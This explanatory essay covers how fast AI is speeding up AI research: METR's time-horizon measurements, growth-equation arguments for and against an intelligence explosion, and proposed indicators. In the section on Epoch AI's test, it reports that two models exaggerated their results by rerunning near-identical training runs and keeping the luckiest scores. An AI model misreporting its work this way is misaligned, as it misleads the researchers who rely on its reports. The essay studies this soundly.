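All of these horizons come from tasks that a computer can score. METR has found similar exponential growth in other subjects, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Sometimes human time isn't a useful measure. In tests of video understanding, METR found little relation between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds.

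The November 2026 update included some open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

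These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning has helped most where answers are easy to check, but they cover only one point in time. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so performance on these tasks may be lagging behind the trend rather than permanently departing from it. If no design is useful, the score is zero even if some designs were nearly good enough. All-or-nothing scoring on benchmarks has the same problem.

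### Time horizons inside AI companies

When Naam compares the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google with the strongest models of September 1, 2026, the gaps are larger than the 33-fold and 41-fold ones. Those models' ECI scores convert to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

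Much of this gap comes from the ECI conversion, which gave much longer horizons than METR measured. METR's own figure of 27 hours, published the day before Naam's essay, is for 50 percent success. If 80 percent horizons are still about five times shorter, the best models were at about 5.4 hours in November, not the 26.7 hours the conversion gave for September. OpenAI's internal horizon is 27 times shorter than 5.4 hours, and Google's is 36 times shorter. These ratios are still large, but the ones above 100 depend on the conversion.

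The gap also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If that figure and the 12-minute horizon describe the same work, a success curve through both crosses 50 percent at about two hours, and METR's 50 percent horizon is only about 13 times as long. Success seems to fall more slowly with task length in OpenAI's work than on METR's tasks, but it is already well below 100 percent on tasks of a few minutes.

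Impossible tasks could produce this pattern. Naam also discusses this objection. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as making a bad idea work. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, but only 59 percent of them to reach 50 percent. A modest number of impossible requests would therefore shorten the 80 percent horizon far more than the 50 percent one. METR avoids most impossible tasks by checking that its tasks have a solution.

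Some of the remaining gap arises because the human times depend on who does the task. An employee who knows the code might finish in two hours what takes a contractor a whole day, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. The standard of success also differs. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result, as a colleague would, instead of relying on an automatic check.

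The length of tasks AI can complete depends heavily on the reliability required, as OpenAI's public statements illustrate. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with an 80 percent horizon of a few minutes, because a system can complete some very long tasks and still fail at many short ones. OpenAI added that people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), describes the agents' performance as uneven.

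If the gap stayed at a factor of 13, company work would trail the benchmark by about 13 months at the current pace or 26 months at the old one. The slow growth that Naam reports between June and October 2026 suggests that the gap is widening. But four months allows only about one doubling at METR's rate, and a change in the mix of work that researchers give to AI could hide that much growth. As researchers learn what the agents can do, they may hand over harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even while ability rises.

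Anthropic has not published comparable figures. It let METR examine internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

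## AI that speeds up AI research

A better AI model can write code, run experiments and analyze results for the people building its successor, whereas a cheaper solar panel does almost nothing to help engineers design the next one. When a technology helps improve itself, progress may accelerate even if nobody hires more researchers. Whether it does depends on how much the extra help contributes and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

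### The equation for research progress

Economists commonly describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, R is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. For AI, A can stand for how efficiently training methods turn computing power into ability. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because teams working at the same time partly duplicate one another. β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

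growth rate = c × R^λ / A^β

If β is 0.4 and effort stays fixed, the growth rate falls by about a quarter each time A doubles. Keeping the trend straight on a logarithmic scale therefore takes ever more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Moore's law held for so long partly because the industry kept adding researchers.

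Now suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of A lets a company run twice as much AI labor on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes faster than the last. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

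Small differences in β can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. With λ at 0.55, each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the one before if β is 0.4, but about 11 percent more if β is 0.7.

### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The total time for all the doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

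| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Total growth | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 4 months |
| 5 | 16.4 | 32-fold | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 26.1 | 1,000-fold | 1.4 months |
| 20 | 35.1 | 1,000,000-fold | 15 days |
| 50 | 39.8 | 10¹⁵-fold | 15 hours |
| 100 | 39.999 | 10³⁰-fold | 5 minutes |

At a constant four months per doubling, the same 40 months would bring only 1,000-fold growth. Infinitely many doublings are impossible, so the formula must fail before month 40. Long before then, the time it takes to train and test a model would limit how fast researchers could make progress. The formula can't be used to predict when that would happen, or how much progress would come first.

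The acceleration is also easy to miss at first, because after five doublings the technology is less than four months ahead of a steady exponential.

In this example, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month and reaches zero at month 40. This kind of growth is hyperbolic.

### A century of accelerating information technology

Hyperbolic curves fit some real data well. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers six measures: device storage capacity, cable transmission speed and machine calculation speed, plus a cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They span several generations of technology, such as mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and include only the record-setters.

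In all six, a constant doubling time fit the data significantly worse than a shrinking one. The fitted hyperbolas reach infinity on specific dates, but the margins of error are far too wide for those dates to mean much. Nagy and colleagues point out that if growth is hyperbolic, it must eventually give way to a different pattern.

They could not establish that it is hyperbolic. Two straight lines joined at a break scored slightly better on five of the six measures, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. A curve whose growth rate grows exponentially, but which never reaches infinity, did almost as well. Although the curves lie close together over the past, they diverge greatly in the future.

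The study is good evidence that a constant percentage rate can be the wrong default over a century, but weak evidence of feedback, because its data contain only performance. Better computers help engineers design computers, but research spending and the number of engineers also grew enormously over the period. In Jones's equation, a fast enough rise in R speeds up progress whether people or machines do the research. To isolate feedback, researchers would need records of research effort as well as performance.

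### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw some of those records when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, though they did not have unrestricted access. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

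The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of treating the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR suggests that either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

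METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company told METR were meant to avoid helping competitors. The redactions cover the reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) and the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The public data make a faster pace likely, but the claim that AI caused it therefore rests largely on METR's judgment.

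### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra's argument starts with the two sources of a model's ability, training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.

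Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range for the labor needed is 4 to 9 times as much. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the present figure to perhaps 10.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added about eight times as much a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a total increase in output of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. Kwa then uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

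speed of research ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, 2.8 times the labor makes research about 1.8 times as fast. But AI may write longer code to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task. Correcting for that lowers the figures to about 2.1 times the labor and 1.5 times the research speed.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In a broader METR survey (2026), participants thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast.

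Cotra also inferred the tenfold speedup from the doubling, so it isn't separate evidence for the doubling. If labor has really increased only threefold, the same reasoning implies that methods improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress is 1.4 times as fast. That happens to match METR's estimate when other companies' models are included.

More experiments could explain part of the acceleration too. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute to try out ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For example, if labor and research compute grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55 percent of their joint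 effect under Greenblatt's exponents. Multiplying this by METR's 80 percent gives AI a 44 percent share. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the size of this correction is uncertain. The correction matters for forecasting because a company can't expand its computing power as easily as it can copy software.

### Epoch AI's test of independent research

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do a whole research project without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen, which trains a model to learn from its own mistakes.

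On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15 percent. Sol also seems to have adapted existing techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores, and their own reasoning identified this as a problem. A researcher using them would have had to check everything.

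Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Neither fully matched the original, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

This is a demanding standard. The test used a single paper, which researchers published because their idea worked, whereas many human projects with the same resources produce nothing useful. Still, an AI that could replace a research team should sometimes succeed and should report its failures honestly.

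### Why the two results are compatible

METR measured people working with AI, while Epoch AI tested AI working without them. An AI that writes code quickly but chooses poor experiments can greatly speed up a team if people choose the experiments, but on its own it may spend thousands of dollars on a bad idea.

The results also cover different kinds of work. METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, and much of that progress can come from engineering, such as building training environments, fixing faulty runs and tuning methods that already work. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also distinguishes tasks with easily checked results from research as a whole. In a related study from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues had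 agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The two findings are compatible because METR did not conclude that AI could already run the research alone. Together they describe a feedback loop that still includes human researchers. As long as it does, the pace of progress depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, as well as on λ and β.

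### The case for a sharp break

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to take over those tasks soon (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They all forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The change shows that their forecast depends heavily on one assessment with a wide range of error.

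Full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because r could still be below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought assumed that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a 60 percent chance that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten.

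Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that better models supply a lot of labor. They provided less evidence about whether labor can keep increasing total effort while compute stays fixed. Davidson therefore treats the findings as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward.

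### The case for bottlenecks

The main argument against a sharp break is that ideas need testing, and tests need chips. Greenblatt's formula allows enough labor to make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula doesn't:

speed = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L and C are labor and research compute as multiples of their starting levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Greenblatt's formula is the case where σ approaches 1. The table keeps compute fixed.

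| σ | Speed with 3 times the labor | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 24 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | No limit |

When labor has only tripled, the three cases look almost the same, although one is already close to its ceiling. Forecasters have the same trouble estimating an S-curve's ceiling from early data. Davidson argues that if progress doubles without hitting a compute bottleneck, the strictest versions of this view are ruled out, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, in which case faster research could not replace growth in training compute.

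Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labor could readily replace compute in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of leading experiments. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the data. For instance, a company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

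Human judgment could also become a bottleneck. If people still choose the projects and check the results, their work will eventually limit how fast research moves. False claims like those in Epoch AI's test would give them more to check. This bottleneck is less permanent than a shortage of chips, because AI judgment may improve. But good judgment is harder to train than coding, since nobody can quickly score whether a research direction was wise.

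The evidence suggests that AI research will keep accelerating in the near term rather than soon reach a limit, because METR found no bottleneck about to take effect. But r may still be 1 or lower, because a company can speed up for a year or two by automating one task after another, then slow down once AI does every task and further gains depend on r alone.

### Signs of feedback inside a company

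If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should be visible inside AI companies before it changes a public trend, because their researchers use new models before customers do. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. When the data included only public models, a single jump at Mythos could explain it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table combines some of the 14 measurements with repeated tests like Epoch AI's.

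| Measurement | What would suggest feedback | Other explanations and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency, compared with research compute and staff | Gains speed up while compute and staff grow no faster | Researchers may have found an unusually productive method |
| Share of research spending that goes to computing rather than people | The share rises and progress speeds up | Chips may cost more, or experiments may be larger |
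| How researchers spend their time | Less time choosing and checking experiments, as well as less coding | People may simply have stopped checking |
| Ratings of individual research tasks | Automation spreads from coding to judgment | The ratings are opinions |
| Tests of rediscovering new methods | Scores approach those of the human researchers | Each test needs a paper the model hasn't seen |

Comparing efficiency gains with research inputs gives the most direct evidence, because these correspond to the terms in Jones's equation. The other measurements can change earlier, but they show only that AI is doing more of the work, which may not speed up progress.

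Randomized trials could measure the effect of AI on individual researchers, but METR found that they have become hard to run because developers are too reluctant to work without AI. Surveys are easier to run, but METR (2026) judged that one used by Anthropic gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

An early indicator can also fail because it is reported too slowly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If progress had doubled in speed, the four months before the review was published contained about eight months of progress at the old rate.
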